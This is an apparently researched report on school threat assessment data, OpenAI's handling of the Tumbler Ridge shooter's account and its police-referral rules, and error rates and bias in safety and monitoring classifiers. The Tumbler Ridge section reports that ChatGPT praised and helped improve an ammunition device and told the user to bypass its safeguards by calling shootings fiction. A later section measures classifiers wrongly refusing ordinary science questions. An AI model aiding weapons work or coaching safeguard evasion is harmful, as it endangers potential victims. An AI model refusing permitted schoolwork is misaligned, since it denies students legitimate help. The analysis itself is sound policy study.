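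A newer study, *Violence following a threat assessment* (2026), covers 2,349 cases in 166 schools across five states, all of which used Cornell's guidelines. It found attempted violence in 10% of them. Daviess (2026) breaks down those attempts in *BTAM*, a review of outcomes published by the research organization CNA.

| | Virginia, 2014–15 | Five states |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,865 | 2,349 |
| Attempts that someone stopped | 49 (2.6%) | 57 (2.4%) |
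| Attempts carried out | 13 (0.7%) | 177 (7.5%) |
| All attempts | 62 (3.3%) | 234 (10.0%) |
| Serious injuries | 0 | 7 (0.3%) |

The two studies found nearly the same share of stopped attempts, so the gap comes almost entirely from attempts that students carried out. Different definitions probably explain much of that gap. Virginia asked schools whether the student had tried to carry out the threat. The five-state study counted attacks that followed a threat assessment, and 102 of the 177 completed attacks injured nobody. If a student threatened to kill a classmate and shoved him a week later, it could be reasonable for a Virginia principal to report no attempt to carry out the threat and for the five-state study to count an attack.

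Virginia's figures depend heavily on the definition used. For 2016–18, the state asked for details only when a team had put the threat in its highest category and the student had then tried to carry it out. By that standard, Cornell and Maeng found 18 attempts among 8,683 threats to others, or 0.2%.

Definitions may not explain the whole difference. At the five-state rate, Virginia's 1,865 cases would have included five or six with serious injuries, but schools reported none. Administrators filled in the Virginia survey after the school year and may have forgotten some incidents or never heard about them. The schools themselves may also have differed.

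A much larger study supports the higher figure. *Student attacks following a school threat assessment* (Kerere, Cornell and colleagues, 2025) examined 14,126 cases in Florida and found attacks in 10.9%, with 38 serious injuries. So 10% is probably the better estimate of how often some kind of violence follows an assessment, and most of that violence is minor.

In Virginia, 84% of the students who made threats could return to their original school. Police arrested 1%, 5% faced charges, and 43% received an out-of-school suspension. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Student Threat Assessment* (2021), 520 of those 805 suspensions were short-term. Schools also referred Black students for assessment at a higher rate than white students.

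### How much does the word "substantive" tell us?

Substantive threats are much more likely than transient ones to lead to violence. Daviess reports that, in the five-state study, students attempted violence after 8% of transient threats, 22% of serious ones and 29% of very serious ones. In Florida, the figures were 7%, 33% and 30%. Very serious threats were no more likely than serious ones to lead to an attack in Florida, which isn't surprising because students who threaten to fight often do, while hardly any who threaten to kill try to.

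*Violence following a threat assessment* reports that the odds of an attack were about 20 times higher for serious threats than for nonserious ones. The ratio from the raw rates is much smaller, about 3 to 5 when serious threats are compared with transient ones. The larger figure may come from adjusting for other factors, or from including cases that teams decided were not threats at all. Kerere and colleagues used those cases as their comparison group and found odds 12 to 13 times higher for substantive threats.

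The largest ratio comes from a 2018 paper by Burnette, Datta and Cornell in the Virginia Youth Violence Project collection. Among 844 Virginia cases, students tried to carry out 19 of 189 substantive threats (10%) and 2 of 655 transient ones (0.3%), so the odds of an attempt were about 36 times higher for substantive threats. However, schools reported both the label and the outcome in the same end-of-year survey, so a principal who knew that a fight had followed might well have remembered the threat as substantive.

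We can also treat the team as a classifier, counting a "substantive" rating as a flag and an attempt to carry out the threat as a real case. Among the 844 cases, the team flagged 19 of the 21 threats that someone attempted to carry out, a sensitivity of 90%, and 170 of the other 823, a false positive rate of 21%. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 4, far below the 90 of the hypothetical district's classifier. The team still reached a positive predictive value of 10% because the base rate among its cases was 2.5%, not 0.1%.

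Florida's data give a similar likelihood ratio but a lower sensitivity. In Cornell's breakdown of about 22,300 Florida cases, teams judged 18% not to be threats, 64% transient, 13% serious and 5% very serious. Combining these shares with the Florida attack rates suggests that only about half of the attacks followed substantive threats. The false positive rate would be about 14%, and the likelihood ratio about 4. These estimates are rough because the two sets of Florida cases are not identical.

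Teams are probably better at judging threats than this likelihood ratio suggests, though nobody knows by how much. They work to prevent the violence they expect, and the calculation counts a substantive threat that a counselor defuses as a false alarm.

School teams don't always agree with trained researchers about which threats are substantive. Burnette and her coauthors had coders classify 148 written case descriptions without knowing the outcomes. They report 70% agreement with the schools and a kappa of 0.53, although the counts in their table work out to 78%. In 28 of the 32 disagreements, the school called the threat substantive and the coders called it transient. In one of those 28 cases, a six-year-old girl got into an argument with her teacher and threatened to kill her. The teacher wasn't worried, but the team chose the more serious label because the target was a teacher and the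 girl had witnessed violence at home.

Teams also underestimate some threats. Daviess describes a Colorado high school student whom a team rated a low-level risk despite his significant history of threatening behavior. In 2013, the student killed a classmate and then himself. The team had not considered all the available information, and its safety plan did not include enough follow-up.

### The 2012 trial

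In 2012, Cornell, Allen and Fan reported a randomized trial of the guidelines in 40 schools in southeastern Virginia. A coin toss determined which schools sent staff to a one-day workshop in the first year and which waited until the second. The researchers compared how the two groups responded to 201 students who had made threats.

| Response to the student | Trained schools | Waiting schools |
|---|---|---|
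| Counseling | 56% | 25% |
| Parent conference | 75% | 55% |
| Long-term suspension | 25% | 49% |
| Transfer to an alternative school | 4% | 20% |

These differences are large, and they remained after the researchers adjusted for the severity of the threat and the student's sex, race and school level. The two groups of schools had punished threats in much the same way before the trial. The trial is good evidence that training can make schools less punitive, but the principals who recorded the outcomes knew which group they were in, and the workshop had encouraged counseling over suspension. Evidence from outside Virginia is more mixed. Daviess cites a 2025 survey of 121 California high schools in which greater use of threat assessment did not reduce suspensions.

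The trial couldn't test whether threat assessment prevents violence. Students carried out only 7 of the 201 threats, too few for a meaningful comparison. Larger studies without a control group can't settle the question either. Cornell and Maeng warn that many of Virginia's threats might not have led to violence even without an assessment. To compare the team's predictions with what would have happened without intervention, researchers would have to leave some dangerous students alone, which would be unethical.

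Cornell developed the guidelines, has a financial interest in the training and helped write most of the studies, which is another reason for caution. He discloses this, and it doesn't make the results wrong. But a large trial by independent researchers would be useful, perhaps one comparing the guidelines with another form of threat assessment.

### Why the same rates won't hold for software alerts

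About 10% of the threats in these studies led to an attempt, but that rate can't be assumed to hold for a district's alerts about violence, because people had already filtered the cases studied. A classmate or teacher had usually heard the threat, knew something about the student and thought it was worth reporting. Most threats are never reported. In Virginia, 86% of the threats were verbal, which presumably means spoken, so typed threats of any kind, let alone those typed to a chatbot, were a small minority.

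Even after this filtering, Florida's teams judged 82% of cases to be transient threats or no threat. Software also flags essays, song lyrics and jokes that no witness would have reported, so the share of alerts that lead to violence is probably well below 10%. Software could also find a few dangerous students who tell nobody but a chatbot. The published results don't separate cases that began with a software alert, so they don't show how many such students there are.

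The number of cases also matters. The average Virginia school handled about seven threat assessments in all of 2017–18, including threats of self-harm, whereas the Lawrence district at first received about that many Gaggle alerts a day. If teams kept the false positive rates calculated above, they would treat roughly 140 to 210 of every 1,000 harmless alerts as substantive threats. The real number might be lower, because a short story is easier to dismiss than a threat shouted at a classmate, but it could easily be higher if a team has to rush its interviews.

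The figures are even less useful for alerts about self-harm. Cornell and Maeng recommend assessing suicide risk separately, partly because counselors may otherwise have to share confidential information with administrators and police. In a related study of 2,861 Virginia cases, only 5% of students had threatened both themselves and others.

Schools could compare software alerts with reports from people without running an expensive trial. For each threat assessment, the team would record whether a person or a program reported the threat, how the team classified it and what happened over the following months. If 18% of the threats people report turn out to be substantive, as in Florida, but only 1% of those reported by software do, a district would know how much staff time it is wasting on software alerts.

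## What happens when an AI company sees the warning signs itself?

A school that receives an alert can ask the student what they meant, but an AI company that finds the same words in its own logs rarely can. It has to decide from little more than the text whether to refuse to answer, close the account, tell a parent or call the police. OpenAI faced this choice in June 2025 over a ChatGPT user in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. The company closed the account but didn't call the police, and eight months later the user killed eight people.

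### The Tumbler Ridge account

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's decision about Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account. An automated system detected the account and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. Van Rootselaar had described scenarios of gun violence over several days, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. About a dozen employees discussed the chats. Some saw a warning of real violence and urged senior managers to contact Canadian police, but management decided against it.

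OpenAI's threshold for a referral was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". The company found no credible and imminent planning, so it banned the account and took no further action. Van Rootselaar also used a second account. OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return missed it, and the company found it only after the shooter's name became public.

On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

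Others besides OpenAI had seen warning signs. Local police had been to the family's home after Van Rootselaar started a fire while on drugs, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026). She had also posted about guns on Reddit and apparently built a Roblox game that simulated a mass shooting at a mall.

Most of what the public knows about the chats comes from Mother Jones magazine, whose reports The Canadian Press summarizes. ChatGPT reportedly called an ammunition device that Van Rootselaar had 3D-printed "super cute" and later advised her on improving it. It also reportedly told her how to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction. If these reports are accurate, OpenAI's failures went beyond the decision about the police, because the chatbot answered questions it should have refused.

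### The new referral rule

The June decision may have correctly applied a bad rule. The attack was eight months away, so the danger probably wasn't imminent in any ordinary sense. A company that waits until danger is imminent will miss people who start talking about violence long before they act, and those are the cases where police have the most time to intervene.

O'Leary wrote in the letter that OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible. Reviewers can now refer a case to the police if they see a potential risk of imminent violence, even if the user never mentions the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under these criteria. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the thresholds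 in its automated systems.

OpenAI's official standard has hardly changed. *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) still refers to an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". But OpenAI now accepts weaker evidence that the standard has been met, and outsiders can't tell how much weaker.

The letter dates the work on the new criteria to "several months" before late February. If OpenAI was already using them before the shooting, reviewing old bans might have led it to report the account to the police in time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later promised to apply the new standards to previously flagged cases. *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (Turki, 2026) reports that in April Altman told the town he was "deeply sorry" that the company hadn't alerted the police.

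### What Canada's courts and Parliament have done

No Canadian law yet sets the threshold. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), which the government introduced in June, would create a Digital Safety Commission and require it to write guidelines on when chatbot companies should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of someone killing or seriously injuring another person.

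That is a much lower bar than OpenAI's. Canadian courts treat suspicion as a lower standard than belief, and the bill doesn't require the danger to be imminent. But the guidelines would set out when companies "should" notify the police, which is weaker than a duty. The Commission would also have to consider privacy and freedom of expression when writing the guidelines.

Under another clause, the bill doesn't require companies to search proactively for harmful content. This gives companies an incentive not to look, since they would then have nothing to report. A commentary on the bill in The Epoch Times raises the opposite concern, that unclear duties and large fines will make companies too cautious. The maximum administrative penalty is C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). It isn't clear that a company could be fined merely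 for failing to notify the RCMP, but the bill also requires measures for intervening in a crisis, and regulations could make those more demanding.

Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) criticizes the government for leaving dozens of such issues to later regulations. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that on December 5, a House of Commons committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year.

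The main court cases are in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports that victims, families and witnesses had brought 37 claims by September 2026. The British Columbia government has since sued too. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI was negligent. OpenAI argues that the cases belong in British Columbia because they concern the province's police, schools, mental health care and gun rules, as Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*.

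On December 3, a federal judge in California ordered that the chat logs be released five days later, except for the conversations about weapons and explosives. The ruling is about secrecy and doesn't decide whether OpenAI should have called the police. British Columbia's privacy commissioner is also investigating, and OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review an order to hand over documents, according to The Canadian Press's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

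### Why one miss can't set the threshold

We can't tell from one shooting whether OpenAI should report every account like this one, because the shooting doesn't show how many users with equally alarming chats never kill anyone. Suppose that in 2025 the company banned 10 such accounts, and that one of the 10 users went on to kill. Reporting all of them would have been worthwhile. Now suppose there were 10,000 such accounts, again with one killer among them. If OpenAI had reported them all, the police would have investigated 9,999 other people, many of them teenagers or people who write violent fiction.

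News coverage makes the problem worse. Reporters and lawyers study a killer's chats line by line, and afterwards the warning signs seem unmistakable. Nobody studies the chats of a user who wrote similar things and then lost interest. Any company that doesn't report everyone will sometimes miss a killer, so a miss doesn't prove that the company's threshold for reporting was too high.

It is also unclear what a referral would have achieved. The police already knew that Van Rootselaar was unstable. A report about gun violence might have led them to check the home for weapons, or only to make one more visit and add a note to a file. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said that OpenAI had the opportunity to prevent the shooting. He may be right, but a referral might not have prevented it.

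Still, OpenAI had more to go on than a classifier's score, because some of the employees who read the chats thought the police should know. Several of the failures also had little to do with the threshold. OpenAI could have caught the second account, refused to help with the ammunition device and reviewed old bans when it changed its criteria, without reporting many more harmless people.

### How many people would a lower bar report?

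The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2026 that OpenAI typically refers 15 to 30 cases a year, which is the best available figure. Some employees wanted to alert the authorities more often, while the legal team argued for users' privacy, according to Inshorts' digest of the article, *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. On those numbers, it refers about one in every 27 to 53 million users each year.

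To estimate how many people a lower bar would add, we would need to know how many accounts OpenAI bans for violence. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page has no count of accounts that the company flagged, reviewed, banned or referred for violence. It does give counts of government requests for user data, including 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, but in those cases the authorities approached OpenAI.

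The table therefore shows what would follow from a range of guesses, assuming 800 million users.

| Accounts banned for violence each year, per million users | Total bans | Referrals if OpenAI reports 1% of bans | If it reports 10% | If it reports all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 8 | 80 | 800 |
| 10 | 8,000 | 80 | 800 | 8,000 |
| 100 | 80,000 | 800 | 8,000 | 80,000 |

A rule that reliably caught cases like Tumbler Ridge would have to cover at least the banned accounts that reviewers seriously disagreed about. If OpenAI bans 10 users per million and reviewers disagree about a tenth of them, the rule would produce 800 referrals a year, roughly 27 to 53 times as many as the Journal reported. The true number could easily be ten times higher or lower.

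The harm to people wrongly reported may be a stronger objection than police workload, at least in Canada. If 2% of ChatGPT's users live there, 800 referrals a year worldwide would mean 16 for Canadian police, and even 8,000 would mean only about three a week. If two of the 800 people referred would otherwise have killed someone, the police would hear about 399 other people for each future killer. Some of those 399 might be dangerous in lesser ways or badly need help, but others would get a police visit because of a short story.

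AI companies can make reports on a large scale. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports about child sexual exploitation, or about 700 a day, to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearinghouse. But an illegal image is itself evidence of a crime, while a description of a shooting may not be evidence of anything. The clearinghouse also reviews each report before sending it to the police, according to OpenAI's child safety report. OpenAI makes referrals about violence directly, so no outside body screens out the weak ones or counts how many proved useful.

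OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing how many accounts it flags, reviews and bans for violence, how many it refers to the police, and what the police found. The number of old cases that met the new criteria when the company reviewed them again would be especially useful. Bill C-34 would make chatbot companies submit a digital safety plan to the new commission, and Parliament could require the plan to include these counts.

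### Alerts to parents

OpenAI handles danger to the user differently from danger to others. When people say they want to hurt themselves, ChatGPT is supposed to acknowledge their feelings and steer them toward help. When someone seems to be planning to harm others, OpenAI sends the chat to a human reviewer who can involve the police, as Gizmodo reported in 2025.

For teenagers, a third possibility is that OpenAI alerts a parent. Parents can link their ChatGPT account to their child's, and OpenAI may notify them by email, text message or push notification if the software and trained reviewers both detect possible signs of acute distress. OpenAI says parents can't read the conversations and receive only the information they need to keep their child safe. Human review should remove some false alarms, but it takes time, and researchers have already criticized the alerts in the teen version of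 ChatGPT as too slow.

The alerts also require the parent's and teenager's accounts to be linked. The teenagers who most need an adult to know may be those whose parents have never heard of the feature. Altman wrote in September 2025 that if a user under 18 was suicidal, OpenAI would try to contact the parents and, if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent, the authorities. That goes further than its practice for adults, and it only works if OpenAI knows which users are under 18.

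In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating whether ChatGPT users are under 18 from signals such as the age of the account and the times of day they are active. This classifier also makes errors. An adult it mistakes for a teenager gets a more restricted chatbot until they prove their age, for instance with a selfie. When it mistakes a teenager for an adult, the teenager loses the extra protection, perhaps without anyone noticing.

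Other companies bar minors from some or all chats. Anthropic enforces its ban on minors partly by looking for users who say in a chat that they are under 18, so that it can close their accounts. Character.AI, which makes role-playing chatbots, stopped offering open-ended chats to minors in November 2025. With a ban, a company doesn't have to decide when to call a parent, but a teenager who lies about their age gets neither the teen safeguards nor the alerts.

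### How common are suicidal chats?

OpenAI published the most useful figures in October 2025. It estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. The company also estimated that 0.05% of messages, or 1 in 2,000, contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. It gave no comparable figure for violence.

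These are estimates for all users, most of whom are adults, and OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure. They are still useful for checking the district of 10,000 students. If every student used ChatGPT each week and the 0.15% applied to them, about 15 would write something explicitly suicidal in a given week. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag 13 or 14 of them, along with about 100 other students, so about one flag in eight would be correct.

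An even smaller share of flags would point to a student about to act. At this volume, a company can't sensibly call a parent or the police whenever the software detects distress. Showing the user a crisis line does much less harm when the software is wrong, so the company can do that far more often.

### When a science question gets no answer

AI companies also run classifiers that block help with biological weapons, chemical weapons or hacking. These classifiers matter to schools because the same subjects come up in ordinary lessons. A student whose class is studying enzymes may ask how nerve agents affect the body, and a computer science teacher may want a simple example of an attack on a database.

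Anthropic has published some of the best measurements of wrongly blocked requests. It uses classifiers that check both what users ask and what Claude answers. In early 2025, the company reported that one version raised Claude's refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. An early prototype had refused 44% of such traffic. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that a newer system refused only 0.05%. Hardly any ordinary users are trying to build a weapon, so nearly all of these refusals were presumably mistakes.

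A biology class could see a much higher rate of wrong refusals than the 0.05% average. Suppose that 1% of all requests concern biology or chemistry and that all the wrong refusals fall on them. The classifiers would then wrongly refuse 5% of those requests, and the rate could be higher for a unit on toxins or viruses. To learn how much this affects schools, a company could run a year of questions from biology, chemistry and computer science courses through its classifiers and publish the share they block in each subject. Teachers could then see which lessons need another source.

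Some companies exempt people with a legitimate need. In February 2026, OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives fewer restrictions to security professionals who verify their identity. Anthropic can exempt vetted customers from its biological and chemical classifiers. These schemes suit laboratories and security firms, but a 16-year-old doing homework is unlikely to qualify, and most teachers won't apply for special access to prepare one lesson.

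Loosening the classifiers for anything that looks like schoolwork or fiction would help these students, but it would also help anyone who pretends to be one of them. Calling the shooting fiction, as ChatGPT reportedly advised Van Rootselaar to do, takes advantage of this kind of exception. Companies can reduce the problem by answering the general question without operational detail, for example by explaining why a nerve agent is deadly but not how to make one. OpenAI says it tries to answer questions about violence this way.

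A wrong refusal, like a school's mistaken block, does far less harm than a wrong report about a person. A student who is refused can rephrase the question, open a textbook or ask a teacher. After a wrong report, a parent or police officer can't easily forget the student's name, and students who fear being reported may ask less in the first place. A chatbot that answered a billion requests a day and wrongly refused 0.05% of them would make 500,000 wrong refusals a day, which a company might reasonably accept to make weapons harder to build. If the chatbot reported each of those requests to the police instead, the police would receive more false reports in an hour than OpenAI would make referrals in several centuries at its reported rate.

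The two can become connected, though, if a company counts blocked requests as evidence against a user. A student researching chemical weapons for a history project might trigger the same classifier a dozen times in an evening, and an automated system could treat the repeated attempts as a sign of harmful intent. OpenAI says that trained staff assess flagged accounts in context and that users can appeal bans. Staff should also check whether the earlier blocks were justified, because repeated errors by the classifier don't add to the evidence against a user.

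## Which students bear the errors?

False alarms can affect some students more than others for four reasons. The software may scan more of what they type, the classifier may misclassify their language more often, staff may respond more harshly to the same alert, and the same response may do them more harm.

Small differences at each step can multiply into a large one. Suppose the software scans twice as many messages per student in one group as in another and wrongly flags 1.5 times as large a share of them. If staff also punish 1.5 times as large a share of the flagged students, the first group gets about 4.5 times as many punishments for false alarms per student. The steps also need different remedies, since a better classifier would not change how harshly staff respond.

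### Students who rely on school devices

Schools monitor the devices they issue far more often than those students own. In CDT's *Sustained Surveillance* (2021), 71% of teachers reported monitoring on school-issued devices and 16% on personal ones. In the 2024–25 survey by Laird and colleagues, the shares work out to about 80% and 26% of all teachers. A student who owns a laptop can therefore avoid much of the monitoring, though less reliably than in 2021.

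Students from poorer families are less likely to have that option. In a survey reported in THE Journal's *Student Device Access Skews Along Income, Racial Lines* (2024), 76% of low-income students owned a laptop, compared with 92% of students from families earning over $100,000. The Washington Informer reports that 78% of teenagers in lower-income households had a computer at home, compared with 93% in households earning $75,000 or more. In both surveys, the poorer group was about three times as likely to lack the device.

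CDT concludes that low-income, Black and Hispanic students face more monitoring because they rely more on school devices. That is a reasonable inference, but the surveys didn't measure how many messages the software scanned. About 95% of teenagers have access to a smartphone, and school software usually can't scan what a student asks ChatGPT on a phone. The gap in scanning between groups of students may therefore be smaller for AI chats than for essays.

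Two other findings suggest a larger gap. Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 American teenagers in autumn 2025 and found that Black and Hispanic teens were more likely than White teens to use chatbots for schoolwork. LAist reports that 51% of students who had charged a phone from a school device said the school's software began syncing with the phone and downloading content.

Students whose messages are scanned more can expect more false flags, even if the classifier has the same error rate for everyone. A vendor that tested it message by message would find no bias, because the difference comes from the number of messages scanned. Suppose errors are independent and occur at the earlier rate of 1 false flag per 10,000 harmless messages. A student with 1,000 scanned messages a year then has about a 10% chance of at least one false flag, while a student with 4,000 has about a 33% chance.

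If the second student sends half of those messages in the evenings and at weekends, turning monitoring off at those times would reduce the risk to about 18%. It would also remove whatever protection monitoring gives the student then. Students who depend on school devices get more of any benefit from monitoring as well as more of the errors, so the case for watching them this closely depends on whether monitoring helps them.

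### How classifiers score dialect

The best-known evidence of language bias is several years old and comes from social media. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, summarize two studies from 2019. In one, models were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The other found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five sets of tweets. Part of the bias came from the people who labeled the training data. When researchers told them a tweet's likely dialect, they were less likely to call it offensive.

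The problem persists in newer models. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 20 pairs of messages with the same content, one in Standard American English and the other in African American English. All but one were more likely to label the African American English version toxic, and the average difference across all 19 was 9 percentage points. All 19 were more likely to label it as expressing anger, by an average of 15 points.

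Names had much less effect than dialect. In a separate experiment with short biographies, 18 of the 19 models rated people with typically Black names as more aggressive, but the average difference was only about 1 percentage point. A vendor could remove a student's name before the model scores a message, but removing the dialect would require rewriting the message.

Twenty constructed pairs are enough to show that dialect affects the models' judgments, but a district can't use them to estimate how many extra false alarms to expect. That number also depends on the threshold. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested a widely used toxicity model that scored African American English as 1.8 times as toxic as Standard American English on average. Suppose a harmless sentence scores 0.30 in Standard American English and 0.54 in African American English. The software flags only the African American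 English version at a threshold of 0.5 and neither version at 0.6, although the scores are equally biased in both cases.

Dialect can also make a model less cautious. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, collected more than 24,000 responses from two open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B. The models refused more often when the user claimed to be Black, but hardly ever when the request was in African American English. The researchers wrote the dialect prompts with help from a language model, and they measured refusals, not alerts. Even so, the result suggests that a safety system could raise more false alarms when students use the word "Black" and miss more real cases when they write in a dialect unfamiliar to the system.

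### Identity terms and reclaimed slurs

A student who writes "I think I'm gay" or asks about the history of a slur may trigger a classifier if those words appeared mostly in abuse in its training data. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including those of OpenAI, Amazon and Google. The services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. They flagged too much content related to Black, LGBTQ, Jewish and Muslim people, including replies that argued against hate speech. They also missed a lot of abuse that contained no obvious slur, especially against LGBTQ people. A classifier for detecting bullying with the same weaknesses could flag a gay student's own writing and miss a classmate's messages mocking them.

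Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves as a sign of pride or friendship, are even harder to classify. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight current systems on 300 social media posts that members of the affected communities had labeled as reclaimed or derogatory. For all slurs combined, Cohen's kappa between the systems and the human labels ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The systems did worst on the n-word, for which nearly all of them scored below 0.

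One of the eight, WildGuard, was built to moderate people's conversations with language models, so it is the closest to what a school would use. It flagged every reclaimed post as a harmful request. The test was somewhat unfair because the posts weren't requests, but students also often send chatbots messages that aren't requests.

Telling a model that reclaimed language is not a violation had limited benefit. Chance and Chang added a line saying so to the policy for another system, ShieldGemma. Its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The model flagged fewer posts of both kinds, much as it would have with a higher threshold, and was more likely to miss real abuse.

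For students who write in languages other than English, a low false positive rate may be a bad sign. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems on hate speech in 11 languages and found that some performed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters. A classifier that never flags Hindi text raises no false alarms in Hindi but misses every real case. If a vendor reports only false positives, its classifier can appear fairest to the students it protects least. Two of the three researchers work for a safety company, which has an interest in finding fault with existing systems, but the problem with reporting only false positives follows from how the rate is calculated.

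None of these studies tested Gaggle, Beacon or Securly's classifier. They are mostly about toxicity and hate speech, so they are more relevant to alerts about bullying and threats than to those about self-harm.

### English learners and AI-writing detectors

A 2023 experiment made the bias of AI-writing detectors against non-native English writers widely known. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reproduces the experiment. The detectors of the time labeled more than half of a set of essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, as AI-generated, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders.

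The researchers traced the difference to predictable wording. Some detectors measure how easily a language model can predict each next word, and a small vocabulary makes writing easier to predict. The detectors flagged far fewer of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT enriched their vocabulary, and more of the eighth-graders' essays after it simplified theirs. So a student who wrote an essay without AI could have lowered the risk of being accused by having ChatGPT enrich its vocabulary.

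Those results no longer describe the best detectors. In the 2020 admissions data from Isley and colleagues, GPTZero wrongly flagged as few as 0.7% of applicants. If a fifth of those applicants had been non-native speakers and every error had fallen on them, GPTZero would have wrongly flagged 3.5% of them. A low overall false-positive rate therefore limits the rate for any sizable group, though one group's rate can still be several times higher than another's.

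Other detectors still make many errors on non-native writing, but not always because it is non-native. *Style as a Confound* compared manuscripts by non-native academics before and after a native speaker edited them. For texts from before ChatGPT, the edits lowered the false positive rate of one detector, MAGE, from 17% to 8%, but raised that of another, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25% to 32%. A third, Binoculars, flagged almost nothing in either version. A school can't know whether a detector penalizes English learners without testing it on work like its own students'.

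*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that Turnitin, whose detector many schools use, responded to the 2023 experiment by saying it found a significant gap only in texts under 300 words, its suggested minimum. Turnitin was testing its own product, but if the finding is right, teachers can avoid much of the problem by not running short answers through the detector. This is especially important for English learners who write short assignments. The same paper mentions anecdotal evidence that both people and detectors mistake autistic students' writing for AI.

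### What happens to students after an alert

The most detailed figures by group come from CDT's *Survey Research on Parent, Student, and Teacher Experiences* (2022), so they concern the older kind of monitoring. CDT asked 348 high school students in monitored schools what had happened to them or another student there because of the monitoring.

| What had happened to the respondent or another student | LGBTQ+ students (78) | Other students (259) |
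|---|---|---|
| Got in trouble for something inappropriate online | 56% | 44% |
| An adult contacted them about their mental health | 46% | 30% |
| A police officer or other adult contacted them about a possible crime | 31% | 19% |

Among the LGBTQ+ students, 29% said that monitoring had "outed" someone by revealing that person's sexual orientation or gender identity without their consent. Among all 348 students, 13% said so.

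These figures are imprecise because they include only 78 LGBTQ+ students. The 29% represents about 23 people, and the margin of error is roughly 10 percentage points either way. The differences in the second and third rows are statistically significant by a standard test, but the difference in the first row falls just short.

The wording of the question is a bigger problem, because everyone who hears about an outing can answer yes, even if monitoring outed only one student in a school of 1,500. LGBTQ+ students probably have more LGBTQ+ friends and are more likely to hear about it, so they could report more outings than their classmates in the same school. The 29% therefore suggests that outing happens often enough for many LGBTQ+ students to know of a case, but it isn't the share of them whom monitoring outed.

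CDT's publications don't quite agree on race. The survey found no significant racial differences in contact with the police or contact about mental health. *Hidden Harms*, a CDT brief based on the same research, says that monitoring leads to disproportionate discipline of Black and Hispanic students, but gives no figures by race. The claim seems to rest mainly on those students' greater use of school devices.

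The survey doesn't rule out a racial gap either. If it included 50 Black and 200 white students, and about 20% of students reported police contact, the two groups would have to differ by about 12 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. A question about "you or another student" is also poor at detecting a racial gap within a school, because Black and white students there would be reporting the same incidents.

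Teachers' answers have a similar weakness. In 2022, 44% of the 897 teachers in monitored schools said the police had contacted at least one student because of a flag. Because this is a share of teachers, it doesn't show how many such incidents each school had.

There is good reason to expect some bias in how staff respond to alerts, because most alerts leave a lot to their judgment. Stewart (2026), in *The equity blind spot in school screen-time policies*, warns that discretionary enforcement of rules about students' devices can widen racial gaps, particularly for Black students. A district could measure this bias by comparing what staff did after similar alerts about different students, but CDT's surveys don't allow that comparison.

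### The same false alarm can do different amounts of harm

A false alarm that might lead to a talk with a counselor during the school day may bring the police at night. In 2022, CDT surveyed 427 teachers whose schools monitored students after hours, and 37% said the after-hours alerts went to an outside public safety body, such as the local police. CDT also found that 53% of teachers at schools with after-hours monitoring knew of students the police had contacted over a flag, compared with 36% at schools where monitoring stopped at the end of the school day.

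Schools that monitor around the clock may be stricter, so monitoring hours don't necessarily explain the whole difference. But students who use a school laptop at home because they have no other may face more false alarms and worse consequences from each one.

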